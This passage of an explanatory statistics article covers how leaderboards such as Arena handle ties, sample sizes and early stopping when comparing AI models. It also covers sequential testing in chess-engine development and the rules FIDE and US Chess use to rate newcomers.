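The measure is also insensitive to lost information. When Tang and colleagues skipped the same number of updates at random, including wins and losses as well as ties, accuracy hardly changed. Since dropping a third of all results had almost no effect, a test of this kind cannot show that ties carry no information. The small gain from skipping ties suggests only that updating on a tie adds some noise when ratings change vote by vote. Arena's leaderboard fits all the votes at once, so the gain may not carry over.

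The researchers tuned the tie margin with tie updates switched on. This could have skewed the comparison, because skipping those updates tends to widen rating gaps, which makes the system forecast fewer ties. They therefore tried a range of margins, and skipping ties did better at every one. It also improved forecasts of who won the decisive votes by a median of 0.7%, and those forecasts don't depend on the margin. That improvement is somewhat expected, since ratings built only from decisive votes should be good at predicting decisive votes.

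To study how ties relate to prompts, the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0 and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. If other prompts produced ties 35% of the time, the easiest ones would do so about 48% of the time. Most other grades made no clear difference, though the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties. These ratios do not show how many of Arena's ties each group of prompts accounts for.

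If their data do mix true ties with "both are bad" votes, the figure for easy prompts may be too low. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts, compared with 17.2% on English prompts in general. That lower share would partly hide a rise in true ties on easy prompts.

The rating gap between two models barely predicted ties. Tang and colleagues sorted all 106,000 votes on text models by this gap. The tie rate was almost flat across nine-tenths of the range and fell only in the tenth with the widest gaps, by 4% to 11%.

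This result is weaker evidence against the tie formulas than it seems, because Davidson's formula also predicts a nearly flat curve among AI models with similar ratings. If equal models tie 35% of the time, the formula gives a tie rate of 34.1% at a gap of 100 points and 31.5% at 200 points, which is a tenth lower than for equal models. The result does rule out the everyday reading of a tie, that the two AI models are about equally good.

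### Giving each AI model its own tie rate

Easy prompts don't fully explain ties, because some pairs of AI models tie more often than others on the same mix of prompts. In data from Stoica and colleagues, the tie rate for pairs among the top 25 AI models ranges from about 15% to about 40%. They estimate that earlier statistical models of ties, which use a single tie parameter, have a prediction error of 10% to 20%.

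They fix this by building a separate tie threshold for each pair from a few numbers per AI model. In the simplest version, each AI model has one number, and the pair's threshold is the sum of the two. An AI model that gives safe, middling answers can then tie often against everyone without being rated close in strength to all of them. This version fits the votes much better, though the order at the top of the ranking hardly changes.

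A rating model with 129 tie numbers will always fit the votes it was built from at least as well as one with a single tie number. Testing it on other votes is fairer. The PyPI page for *leaderbot*, the researchers' software, reports the average error on both sets of votes, and the numbers are comparable within each column.

| Rating model | Tie parameters | Error on the votes used for fitting | Error on held-out votes |
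|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | One for all | 35.9 | 26.0 |
| Davidson | One per AI model | 28.2 | 25.4 |
| Rao–Kupper | One for all | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Rao–Kupper | One per AI model | 31.9 | 29.8 |

The extra tie numbers cut the error of Davidson's formula by 21% on the votes used for fitting but by only 2% on new votes. They made the predictions of Rao and Kupper's formula for new votes 17% worse, although that version also had extra terms for correlations between AI models, which may be partly responsible. Most of the improvement in fit was therefore overfitting, meaning that the extra numbers captured chance patterns in the votes. Some of the fits that Stoica and colleagues ranked used up to 20 tie numbers per AI model, which increases the risk of overfitting.

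One tie parameter describes an AI model's overall record fairly well. Tie rates for the top 20 AI models listed on the PyPI page range only from 20% to 25%, and a Davidson fit reproduces each model's shares of wins, losses and ties to within about a percentage point. The errors are larger for individual pairs of models.

Bakshi and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026 with far fewer extra parameters. Their correction for related AI models adds four to six parameters and predicts held-out votes better, mostly because it models ties. The order of the leaderboard again barely changed. When they froze the correction and applied it to newly released AI models, the gain in head-to-head odds was too small to establish. Modelling ties seems to help more with forecasting votes, including ties, than with deciding which AI model is better.

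### Ties from AI judges

Many evaluations use an AI system instead of human voters, and the tie rate then depends heavily on which system is judging. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and AI verdicts on pairs of written arguments. People called a tie in 14% to 18% of 13,952 comparisons, depending on whether they were judging logic, rhetoric or how well the argument served the debate. Mistral-7B, a small AI model, called a tie in up to 92% when told to reason step by step. Giving the AI judges worked examples first removed this tendency but made them favour one of the two arguments more strongly. Larger AI judges called fewer ties but picked the first argument more often than the second.

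How often a judge declares ties can have a very large effect on ratings. Suppose two AI judges both prefer A in three-quarters of the games where they pick a winner. A judge that ties 92% of the time gives A 6 wins, 2 losses and 92 ties in 100 games, which is a rating gap of 14 points if ties count as half a win. A judge that ties 16% of the time gives A 63 wins, 21 losses and 16 ties, a gap of 156 points. Pooling their verdicts therefore requires a separate tie parameter for each judge, and probably for each set of instructions.

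### Dropping, down-weighting or explaining ties

Dropping ties barely reduces the precision of the estimated gap between two AI models close in strength. Under Davidson's formula, with a 35% tie rate between equal models and the tie parameter already known from other games, ties between such models add no information about the gap beyond what the decisive games provide. Counting ties adds as much precision as playing 3% more games at a gap of 100 points, and 12% more at 200 points. This gain depends on ties becoming rarer as the gap grows, and on Arena they do so only slightly.

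Unlike the half-point rule, dropping ties also keeps voters' rising standards and the mix of easy and hard prompts from affecting the ratings. Under the half-point rule, the same two AI models will look closer together on a site that attracts easier questions. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the ratings, since someone choosing an AI model for easy work should know that the choice hardly matters.

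Giving ties less weight is a compromise between the half-point rule and dropping ties. For the earlier record of 40 wins, 25 losses and 35 ties, counting each tie as half a game, split evenly between the two sides, gives a gap of 64 points, compared with 52 under the half-point rule and 82 with ties dropped. No evidence favours any particular weight in between, and the resulting gap has no simple meaning because it corresponds to neither an expected score nor a win rate among decisive votes.

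Explaining ties by the prompt is the most attractive option in principle, and Tang and colleagues recommend it, although they did not build such a rating model. The tie parameter would be larger for easy prompts and smaller for hard ones, so ties that occur because a prompt is easy would be explained by the prompt instead of by the models' ratings. Data for this already exist, because LMSYS had an AI system tag the prompts in its public log with seven signs of difficulty, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge.

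The likely gain is modest, though. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, those tags and the prompt's language, length and topic together explained only about 2% of the variation in "both are bad" votes on a given pair. Ties may be more predictable, but a risk ratio of 1.37 for the very easiest prompts does not suggest a large difference.

Dropping ties is therefore the best default for finding out which of two similar AI models people prefer, provided that the tie rate appears next to the rating. It is a poor choice when models differ a lot in how often they tie, because it can then reverse their order. It is better to leave "both are bad" votes out of the rating and report them as a separate measure of quality. Chen and colleagues propose collecting the two judgements separately, by making every voter pick a winner and then asking whether the answers were acceptable. A voter who sees no difference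 would then have to guess, which is the same coin toss as in the half-point rule.

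## How many games does it take to tell two models apart?

Luck limits how small a gap a leaderboard can detect, however it treats ties. Two AI models that voters like equally well will rarely have exactly equal scores after 1,000 games, so a lead is evidence that voters prefer one model only if it is large compared with the differences that luck alone produces.

### A rule for sample size

Those swings follow a simple formula when two competitors are close in strength. The score then has a variance of (1 − t)/4 per game, where t is the share of ties. Over n games, the standard error of the average score is ½ × √((1 − t)/n). Near an even score, one percentage point of score is worth 6.95 Elo points, because the Elo curve has a slope of 4 × 400/ln 10 there. Multiplying the two gives

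standard error of the gap ≈ 347 × √((1 − t) / n)

After 1,000 games without ties, the standard error of the Elo gap between two equal AI models is 11 points. About one such match in 20 would show a gap of more than 22 points either way.

Planning a comparison takes two more choices. The first is how often to accept a false alarm, usually 5%, which means declaring a difference only when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The second is how often the comparison should detect a real difference, usually 80%, which statisticians call its power. For the measured gap to clear the 1.96 line 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting the true gap D equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

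n ≈ 947,000 × (1 − t) / D²

| True gap (Elo points) | Stronger side's score | Games with no ties | Games with 35% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 95 | 62 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 250 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 | 154,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of games needed. The formula assumes a small gap but is still fairly accurate at larger ones. At 100 points, it gives 95 games, while a calculation without that assumption gives 98.

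Ties help in the last column only because it holds the half-point gap fixed. Suppose instead that A wins a fixed 51.4% of the decisive games, a 10-point lead with ties dropped. A team needs about 9,500 decisive games to detect that lead, or 14,600 games in total if 35% are ties.

The numbers in the table also apply only when the two models play each other. On a leaderboard they mostly play other opponents, so each rating has its own error and the errors add up. Each model then needs twice as many games as the table lists, or four times as many in total. This is a good reason to match close rivals directly, as Chatbot Arena was doing in 2024.

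### The top of Arena's leaderboard

In the first week of September 2026, the top two AI models on Arena's text leaderboard were 2 points apart, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. For the week of 16–22 November, IT之家 reported two newer models in the lead, 7 points apart. The November ratings match Arena's own page for 22 November.

| Week | AI model | Rating and published interval | Votes | Interval from the simple rule |
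|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August–6 September | Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 ±5 | 27,189 | ±3.6 |
| 31 August–6 September | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,505 ±4 | 72,099 | ±2.2 |
| 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 ±10 | 4,262 | ±9.1 |
| 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 ±5 | 27,193 | ±3.6 |

The last column uses a tie rate of 24%, based on two versions of the leaderboard that Arena published in mid-November, one with ties and one without. Argon had 20,779 votes on the first and 15,792 on the second, so 24% of its votes were ties. Carbon's share was 23%.

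Neither lead is distinguishable from chance. The published intervals imply standard errors of 5.1 points for Carbon and 2.6 for Argon, which combine to 5.7 if the errors are independent. Carbon's 7-point lead is 1.2 standard errors, and a 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 18. The September lead was 0.6 standard errors. The simple rule's narrower intervals would raise the two leads only to 1.4 and 0.9 standard errors.

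The gap at the top can also change when the leader's vote count barely does. A week earlier, Carbon had 4,273 votes and led Argon by 4 points, 1,526 to 1,522. Carbon's vote count then fell by 11, presumably because Arena filters out some votes after they are cast, while Argon gained more than 6,000 votes. Over the same week, Carbon's lead grew to 7 points.

To detect a 7-point gap 80% of the time, the standard error of the gap has to be no more than 2.5 points. Argon's own standard error is already that large, so extra votes for Carbon alone would not be enough. The 2-point gap in September is too small to detect in practice, because at a 24% tie rate it would take about 180,000 direct games, or 360,000 votes for each model if they played only other opponents. The most-voted model in the top 300 of Arena's mid-November table had 194,909 votes. Eleven weeks after the September snapshot, Claude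 Fable 5 had 18,000 more votes and Claude Opus 4.6 had 12,000 more, and they were 1 point apart, a difference a user would hardly notice.

### Why the published intervals are wider

All four published intervals are wider than the simple rule predicts, and the difference is proportionally larger for AI models with many votes. Argon's interval is as wide as the rule would predict for a model with about half as many votes.

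Arena attributes this to its reweighting of votes, which it revised in July 2025. Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the votes. If half of an AI model's votes carry three times the weight of the other half, 1,000 votes hold as much information as 800 equally weighted ones. Arena said at the time that its intervals had widened and that more AI models would tie in rank as a result.

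Two other causes probably contribute. The rule treats the opponents' ratings as exact, but they are estimates, and their errors do not shrink when an AI model collects more votes of its own. The rule also assumes even matches. Without ties, a game between models 100 points apart gives 8% less information about the gap than a game between equally rated models, and at 200 points, 27% less. Since August 2025 the vote counts have included battles against models that are no longer listed, so missing games are not the explanation.

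According to its changelog, Arena adopted a closed-form method for computing intervals in July 2025. The method uses the sandwich variance from the central limit theorem for M-estimators, and Arena found that the new intervals agreed closely with bootstrap intervals. They should therefore already account for ties, so the standard error of 3.3 points quoted earlier for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably needs no correction.

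Arena's tie-free table supports this. Dropping ties should multiply both the gaps and their errors by 1/(1 − t), or about 1.3. Without ties, Carbon's interval is ±13 instead of ±10, and Argon's is ±7 instead of ±5. If Arena calculated the intervals as though every game were a coin toss, they would have widened only to about ±11 and ±6. The gap between first and hundredth place also grows by a factor of 1.3, from 87 points to 113.

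### Stopping when one side is ahead

The sample-size rule works only if the number of games is fixed in advance, but many people watch the score and stop when it looks convincing.

Suppose two AI models are exactly equal and a team decides to stop as soon as one of them is 10 wins ahead. The lead changes by one with each decisive game, and this random walk always reaches 10 for one model or the other, after 100 decisive games on average. The team will always declare a winner, typically by about 55 to 45.

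Waiting for a statistically significant lead instead of stopping at any lead reduces false alarms, but repeated testing still produces too many. A team that tests two equal AI models once, at the end, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests after each of two equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance is 8%. With five batches it is 14%, with ten 19%, and with a hundred 37%. Each extra check adds less than 5 points because the checks share most of their games, but the chance keeps growing and approaches 100% as the number of games increases without limit.

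Stopping early also exaggerates the gap. After 100 games without ties, a lead must be at least 68 points to be significant. If the true lead is 10 points, a team that stops there with a significant lead will report one at least 6.8 times the true size.

Live leaderboards make this easy to do by accident, since a company can announce its success on the first day its AI model reaches the top. Arena's rules remove one form of the problem, because Arena does not pause or end testing of a publicly available AI model once it begins, and it publishes the score whatever the result. But companies can withdraw unreleased AI models from testing.

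### The sequential probability ratio test

Chess programmers needed a way to stop tests early without being misled by chance results. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test almost every proposed change, or patch, on a public system called Fishtest. Volunteers lend their computers to play games between the patched and current versions. Most useful patches gain only an Elo point or two, so a fixed-length test would need hundreds of thousands of games, even for plainly bad patches.

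Fishtest instead uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A test compares two specific claims about the gap between the versions. One, H0, puts it at a lower value, such as 0 points, and the other, H1, puts it at a higher value, such as 2. After each batch of games, the system calculates how much more probable the results are under H1 than under H0. In its simplest form, the calculation is a sum over wins, losses and draws, as in the code of Debian's *SPRT.cpp*:

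LLR = W × ln(p₁(win)/p₀(win)) + L × ln(p₁(loss)/p₀(loss)) + D × ln(p₁(draw)/p₀(draw))

Here LLR is the log-likelihood ratio, W, L and D count the wins, losses and draws, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities under H1 and H0. The patch passes if the LLR rises above ln((1 − β)/α) and fails if it drops below ln(β/(1 − α)). The false-pass rate α is the chance of passing a patch when H0 is true, and β is the chance of failing one when H1 is true. Engine testers commonly set both to 5%, as in the command mvanthoor asks about in *cutechess-cli SPRT*. The limits are then +2.94 and −2.94, so the test ends when the results are 19 times as probable under one claim as under the other.

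Constant checking does no harm here. If H0 is true, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 however many games have been played. Because the ratio is also positive and starts at 1, its chance of ever reaching 19 is at most 1 in 19, no matter how often it is checked.

In real tests, the draw rate is also unknown. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest uses a generalized version of the test, which replaces unknown quantities with their best-fitting values under each hypothesis. Fishtest also counts games in pairs, because the results of the two games in a pair are related.

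Fishtest sets its bounds in normalized Elo, which divides the gap by how much results vary from game to game. Normalized Elo equals ordinary Elo when no games are drawn and the sides are nearly equal. If 35% of games are drawn, an ordinary gap of 2 points is about 2.5 normalized points. The expected length of a test therefore depends only on the bounds and the patch's normalized gap, whatever the draw rate. Likewise, the no-ties column in the earlier table gives the right number of games at any tie rate if its gaps are read as normalized Elo.

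The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists typical bounds for the test. The average numbers of games below come from Wald's approximations, assuming 5% error rates and treating the bounds as normalized Elo.

| Bounds | Typical use | Average games if the true gap is at either bound | Average games if it is halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Stockfish, short games | 160,000 | 262,000 |
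| 0.5 to 2.5 | Stockfish, long games | 160,000 | 262,000 |
| 0 to 3 | Top 30 engines | 71,000 | 116,000 |
| 0 to 5 | Top 200 engines | 26,000 | 42,000 |
| 0 to 10 | All other engines | 6,400 | 10,500 |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 327,000 games for the Stockfish bounds. On average, the sequential test needs half as many when the true difference is at one of the bounds, and a fifth fewer in the worst case, when it is halfway between them. A clearly bad patch fails much sooner, after about 59,000 games on average if it loses 2 points. An unlucky test can still run longer than the fixed-length one.

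A standard patch has to pass two rounds of games, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. The first gives each side 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and the second gives six times as long. A patch that changes nothing has a 5% chance of passing the first round and about a 1.2% chance of passing the second, because its bounds are higher. If the rounds are independent, about one such patch in 1,700 passes both.

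Patches that simplify the code get easier bounds, −1.75 to 0.25, because shorter code is useful even without a gain in strength. A simplification that doesn't change strength passes about 90% of the time.

The test allows for checking the results repeatedly, but not for trying many variants of an idea. If a developer tests five useless variants once each, with a 5% false-pass rate, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* therefore sets a limit of about four or five tries per idea. It also warns that the estimated gains of patches that passed are too high, because lucky patches are more likely to pass. The estimates are unbiased only across all patches, including the failures. When developers later measure Stockfish's total progress, it is usually smaller than the sum of the individual gains.

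A team choosing between two versions of an AI product could use the same method with wider bounds. In *sprt and margin of error*, Gary Linscott, a Fishtest developer, advised people who expect large differences to choose different bounds from Stockfish's, which suit small improvements. With bounds of 0 and 50 points, a test would take about 260 games on average if the true difference is at either bound and 420 if it is halfway between, compared with 520 for a fixed test. These figures assume independent votes, which 260 judgements from three colleagues would not be. The method also gives only a yes-or-no result for one pair, so it can't replace a leaderboard's ratings.

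### Minimum votes and preliminary scores

Arena's 1,000-vote minimum is a simpler safeguard, though Arena also waits for a model's rating to stabilize, which typically takes more votes. At 1,000 votes and a 24% tie rate, the simple rule gives an interval of ±19 points. That is enough votes to detect a 27-point difference from a well-measured rival 80% of the time. In November, the top 15 models were within 34 points of each other, so 1,000 votes can show that a new model is near the top but not its exact rank.

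In practice, Arena usually waits for more votes than its minimum. Two AI models that joined the text leaderboard in the week of 16–22 November had 5,555 and 5,216 votes, with intervals of ±9. But the minimum does not seem to apply to every category. The leader of one category board had 605 votes and a rating of 1,564 ±25, and second place was at 1,545 ±12.

A stable rating can still be inaccurate. Each new vote moves a running average less, so the average settles as votes accumulate, but it can settle some distance from the true value.

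The "preliminary" label, which Arena introduced in September 2025, depends on when votes were cast and is a poor guide to precision. It marks models that Arena tested anonymously before their public release, and it stays until enough new votes have come in after the release. Arena does not say how many are enough. Under an earlier rule, Arena announced such scores after 2,000 votes, counting from the start of testing. In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) was still preliminary with 5,125 votes and an interval of ±9.

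Early scores at the top deserve particular caution, because an AI model that debuts in first place is more likely than others to have been lucky. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Max) entered Arena's web development leaderboard in first place in early September, with a rating of 1,797 ±24 from 1,199 votes. By late November it had 9,391 votes and a rating of 1,764. The ratings of three other models that appear in the weekly digests from both dates fell by 0 to 15 points, so a change in the field may explain part of the 33-point drop, but probably not all of it.

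A minimum based on interval width would be more informative than one based on vote count. At a 24% tie rate, the simple rule gives an interval of ±10 points after about 3,500 votes and ±5 after about 14,000. Arena's reweighting would increase the number of votes needed for each.

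## What can be said about a competitor that has played only a few games?

A competitor that has won all five of its games is probably good, but the Bradley–Terry model cannot estimate how good. Suppose its opponents are all rated 1,000. If the competitor's true rating is 1,100, it has a 64% chance of winning each game and an 11% chance of winning all five. At 1,400 the chance of five wins is 62%, at 1,800 it is 95%, and at 2,200 it is 99.5%. A higher rating always makes five wins more probable, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite.

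Winning all five games still puts a lower limit on a competitor's rating. A competitor 15 points weaker than its opponents would do this only 2.5% of the time, so a 95% confidence interval starts 15 points below the opponents' rating and has no upper limit.

### Ford's condition

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that a single set of finite ratings fits the results best if and only if, however the competitors are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

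The condition fails if any competitor is unbeaten, since one of the possible splits puts that competitor in a group alone, and it also fails if any competitor has lost every game. It can fail even when every competitor has both won and lost. Suppose three new AI models trade wins among themselves and win every game against three older ones, which also trade wins among themselves. The fitted gap between the new and old models is then infinite. If the two groups have never played each other, every gap between them fits the results equally well.

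If a tie counts as half a win for each side, one tie between two groups of competitors is enough to keep the estimated rating gap between them finite. Ties also make perfect records rarer. An average competitor wins five games in a row about 3% of the time without ties and 0.4% of the time if 35% of games are ties.

### Adding imaginary games

The usual remedy is to give every competitor a few games that it never played. Suppose a newcomer scores S points in n games against opponents with the same rating. Adding m drawn games against another opponent with that rating changes the estimated gap to

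gap = 400 × log10[(S + m/2) / (n − S + m/2)]

Adding two imaginary draws to a 5–0 record gives a lead of 311 points instead of an infinite one, and adding them to a 3–2 record gives 50 points instead of 70. After 600 wins and 400 losses, they reduce the lead only from 70.4 points to 70.3. This pull towards a middle value, which weakens as real games accumulate, is called shrinkage.

Adding imaginary games to a newcomer's record is equivalent to putting a prior on its rating. Two draws multiply the likelihood by p(1 − p), where p is the newcomer's chance of beating the imaginary opponent. Plotted against the newcomer's rating, p(1 − p) is a bell-shaped curve centred on the opponent's rating, with a standard deviation of 315 points. Adding two draws therefore amounts to believing, before any games, that the newcomer is probably within a few hundred points of the imaginary opponent. Adding twenty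 draws would amount to a much firmer belief, with a standard deviation of about 80 points.

A statistician can also write the prior down directly, most often as a normal curve. If it has centre c and standard deviation τ, and the games alone give a rating with standard error s, then approximately

shrunken rating = c + (raw rating − c) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Software often calls this regularisation or a ridge penalty.

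### FIDE's two draws against 1,800

The international chess federation, FIDE, has used imaginary games to calculate new players' first ratings since March 2024. Under the regulations FIDE (2023) approved the previous December, a new player needs at least five games against rated opponents, which can come from several tournaments within 26 months. FIDE then adds two draws against imaginary opponents rated 1,800. It averages the ratings of all the opponents, real and imaginary, and uses a table to convert the player's percentage score to a rating difference.

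For example, a newcomer might score 3 out of 5 against opponents averaging 1,900. Adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1,800 makes the score 4 out of 7, or 57%, and lowers the average opponent rating to (5 × 1,900 + 2 × 1,800)/7 = 1,871.4. The table gives 50 points for a 57% score, so the initial rating is 1,921. Without the imaginary games, the 60% score would be worth 72 points and the rating would be 1,972.

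A newcomer who wins all five games scores 6 out of 7, or 86%, when the two imaginary draws are included. FIDE's table converts that to a rating difference of 309 points, which gives a rating of 2,180. Without the imaginary games, the score would be 100%, for which FIDE's rules call the rating difference "necessarily indeterminate". The rules show it "notionally as 800", which would make the rating 2,700, about the level of the world's top few dozen players.

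FIDE did not give such ratings before 2024 because a different rule limited them. In 2022 and 2023, according to FIDE's *Table of changes Rating Regulations*, a newcomer with a winning score received the opponents' average rating plus 20 points for each half point above 50%.

| Score against opponents averaging 1,900 | Table alone | Rule in 2022–2023 | Rule since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 5 | 1,660 | 1,660 | 1,713 |
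| 2 out of 5 | 1,828 | 1,828 | 1,821 |
| 3 out of 5 | 1,972 | 1,920 | 1,921 |
| 4 out of 5 | 2,140 | 1,960 | 2,029 |
| 5 out of 5 | 2,700 (notional) | 2,000 | 2,180 |

For strong newcomers the new rule is therefore the more generous one. The old bonus grew by the same 20 points for every half point, which understated what a very high score implies. (The table of changes still printed the old bonus alongside the imaginary draws, which would have put the 3-out-of-5 newcomer on 1,891. The regulations in force dropped it, in line with the press release in which FIDE announced the reform.)

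The imaginary opponents always have a rating of 1,800. This raises the rating of a newcomer who scores 3 out of 5 against opponents averaging 1,500 from 1,572 to 1,636, but it lowers the ratings of newcomers who face stronger opponents. Ratings are also capped at 2,200, so a perfect score against opponents averaging 2,000 gives 2,200 instead of the calculated 2,252.

The choice of 1,800 makes more sense given another part of the reform. In the same month, FIDE raised every rating below 2,000 by 40% of its distance from 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 became 1,700 and one of about 1,667 became 1,800.

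The pull of the two imaginary draws weakens as a newcomer plays more games. A newcomer who scores 12 out of 20 against the same 1,900 opposition starts at 1,956, only 16 points below the 1,972 that the table alone would give. Oddly, FIDE ignores a newcomer's first event if the score is zero, although the imaginary draws would give a usable rating of 1,562 after five losses against 1,900 opposition.

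### K as a stand-in for uncertainty

An initial rating from five games is rough. If we count the imaginary draws as real evidence, the newcomer's rating of 1,921 is uncertain by about 130 points, so the player's true strength could easily be 1,750 or 2,100. FIDE's rating list gives each player's rating, title, federation, ID number, year of birth, gender, number of games in the latest rating period, and K, but no margin of error. The number of games covers only one month's list, so it does not show how much evidence the rating is based on.

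K is the closest thing on the list to a measure of uncertainty. It is 40 for new players until they have completed 30 games, then 20. It drops to 10 once a player's rating reaches 2,400 and stays at 10 even if the rating later falls. Players under 18 keep a K of 40 while their rating is below 2,300.

Near an even score, one extra point over n games raises a player's estimated rating by about 695/n points. The ideal Elo K-factor for a player whose strength never changes would therefore be about 695 divided by the number of games played so far.

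By that standard, a K of 40 suits a player with 17 games, a K of 20 one with 35, and a K of 10 one with 70. FIDE's switch from 40 to 20 after 30 games is close to the ideal. But the ideal K is 87 right after a player gets an initial rating from five games, counting the two imaginary draws and the next game. FIDE's K of 40 therefore moves newcomers' ratings less than half as fast as it should when those ratings are least reliable.

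FIDE's rules also limit K so that K times the number of games in a period never exceeds 700, which is almost the same as 695. At the limit, the period's games count about as much as they would if the player had no earlier record, and a higher K would overshoot.

K is crude in other ways. A K of 40 can mean that a player is new or that a player is 15 and improving quickly, and K alone doesn't show which. K also doesn't rise when a player returns after ten years away. Glickman's Glicko rating system avoids these problems by giving each player a separate measure of uncertainty.

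A system that updates ratings after each game can also let a rating rise without limit. Until October 2025, FIDE treated every rating gap above 400 points as a gap of 400, so a top player gained 0.8 points for each win over a much weaker opponent. According to Chess.com's *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1,800. FIDE now uses the full gap for players rated 2,650 or more, and they gain nothing for beating someone more than 735 points weaker.

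FIDE did not change its rules for newcomers or its K schedule in 2026, judging by the Council and General Assembly decisions that FIDE (2026) lists up to 24 November. It did change which games count, and began to accept some faster games for standard ratings at approved major events. After a vote in September, its Council plans to make 60 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move a normal time limit that needs no special approval, according to ChessBase's *FIDE General Assembly adopts resolution on shorter time controls* (2026).

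### Provisional ratings in the United States

US Chess, the American federation, publishes a rating after four games but marks it as provisional until the player has more than 25. It shows the number of games after a provisional rating, so 1213/16 means a rating of 1,213 from 16 games. That number can include up to ten extra games for players who already had a rating from another system, such as FIDE's.

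*The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives a formula for players with eight games or fewer. It finds the rating at which the player's expected score equals the actual score, counting the player's earlier rating as a set of drawn games against an opponent with that same rating. FIDE also adds imaginary draws, but the US Chess formula centres them on the player's earlier rating.

A complete newcomer has no earlier rating, so the formula uses no imaginary games. Adults start from a placeholder rating of 1,300 that has no weight in the calculation. Against five opponents rated 1,900, a score of 3 out of 5 gives a rating of 1,980 and a perfect score gives 2,300, compared with 1,921 and 2,180 under FIDE's rule. The perfect score gives a finite rating only because this formula replaces the Elo curve with a straight line that reaches an expected score of 100% at a gap of 400 points.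 The algorithm stops at the first rating whose expected score matches the actual score.

For everyone else, K is 800/(N′ + m), where m is the number of games in the event and N′ is the effective number of games before it. This is close to the ideal value, 695 divided by the number of games. N′ is capped at 50, and the cap is lower for weaker players, whose ratings are less certain. A player rated 1,700 counts as having played at most 20 games, however many they have played, so their K in a five-round event is at least 32. For the highest-rated players, the minimum in such an event is 14.5.

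A prior can be wrong, as when US Chess began using a faulty formula in March 2024 to convert FIDE ratings into starting ratings for players new to its system. *Ratings Committee Report* (Glickman, 2025) describes how a rerating with the corrected formula typically lowered the affected ratings by about 200 points. A converted FIDE rating of 2,000 or less carries the same weight as five games, so a player who started with one would still have been rated about 100 points too high after five real games.

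The federation may yet publish a proper measure of uncertainty. In February 2024, its ratings committee proposed calculating each player's rating variability, and according to Glickman's *US Chess Ratings* page, the executive board was still reviewing the proposal in 2026.

### New AI models on Arena

Infinite ratings are not a concern on Arena's main leaderboard because of its 1,000-vote minimum. The reweighting in its Arena-Rank package affects newcomers more subtly, though LMArena gives no formula for the weights.

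If a ranking uses weights like Chatbot Arena's in 2024, each pair of models counts about equally, however many games the pair has played. Suppose a newcomer wins 450 of 900 games against A and 70 of 100 against B, and that A and B have equal, well-established ratings based on thousands of other games. Counting every game equally gives the newcomer a 52% win rate and a 14-point lead over A and B, while counting the two pairs equally gives it a 60% win rate and a 70-point lead.

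The second figure better estimates how the newcomer would do against a balanced mix of opponents, but it is less precise because half of it rests on 100 games. The 95% interval widens from ±21 points to ±35. Reweighting corrects for a lopsided schedule but not for having few games. It also uses no prior, so a newcomer that got lucky keeps an inflated score.

Regularisation pulls a newcomer's rating towards the middle. Suppose a leaderboard used a prior centred on the average rating of its models, with a standard deviation of 100 points, and a newcomer's votes alone put it 150 points above that average. If 24% of votes were ties, the pull would be as follows.

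| Votes for the newcomer | Standard error before shrinkage | Points lost to shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 | 23 |
| 200 | 21 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 0.3 |

At Arena's minimum vote count, the regularisation penalty is about one point, which is small compared with the standard error and would rarely lower a newcomer's rank by more than one place. Regularisation matters far more in a company's internal test with 50 votes, or on a leaderboard that splits its votes among many kinds of task.

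### Borrowing strength from other tasks

Most people want an AI model for a particular task, such as mathematics or creative writing. Ranking models separately for each task leaves few games per model in each ranking. The usual alternative, pooling all the votes, hides differences between tasks.

*Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) proposes a compromise. It puts the ratings in a table, with a row for each task and a column for each AI model, and assumes that a few underlying abilities explain the whole table. Each model has a score on each ability, each ability has a weight for each task, and a model's rating on a task is the weighted sum of its scores. With ten tasks, 30 models and three abilities, the method estimates 108 free parameters, compared with 290 for ten separate Bradley–Terry fits. Because the tasks share the same abilities, each vote on coding also provides a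 little information about ratings on mathematics.

The fitting has three steps, each using a different third of the votes. The first estimates the whole table at once, with a penalty that favours tables a few abilities can explain. The second takes the task weights from that table and re-estimates each AI model's abilities from its own games, allowing for how strong its opponents were. The third holds the abilities fixed and re-estimates the task weights. The last two steps are needed because the first gets the table right on average but can be badly wrong about one model, which is enough to make a top-five list wrong.

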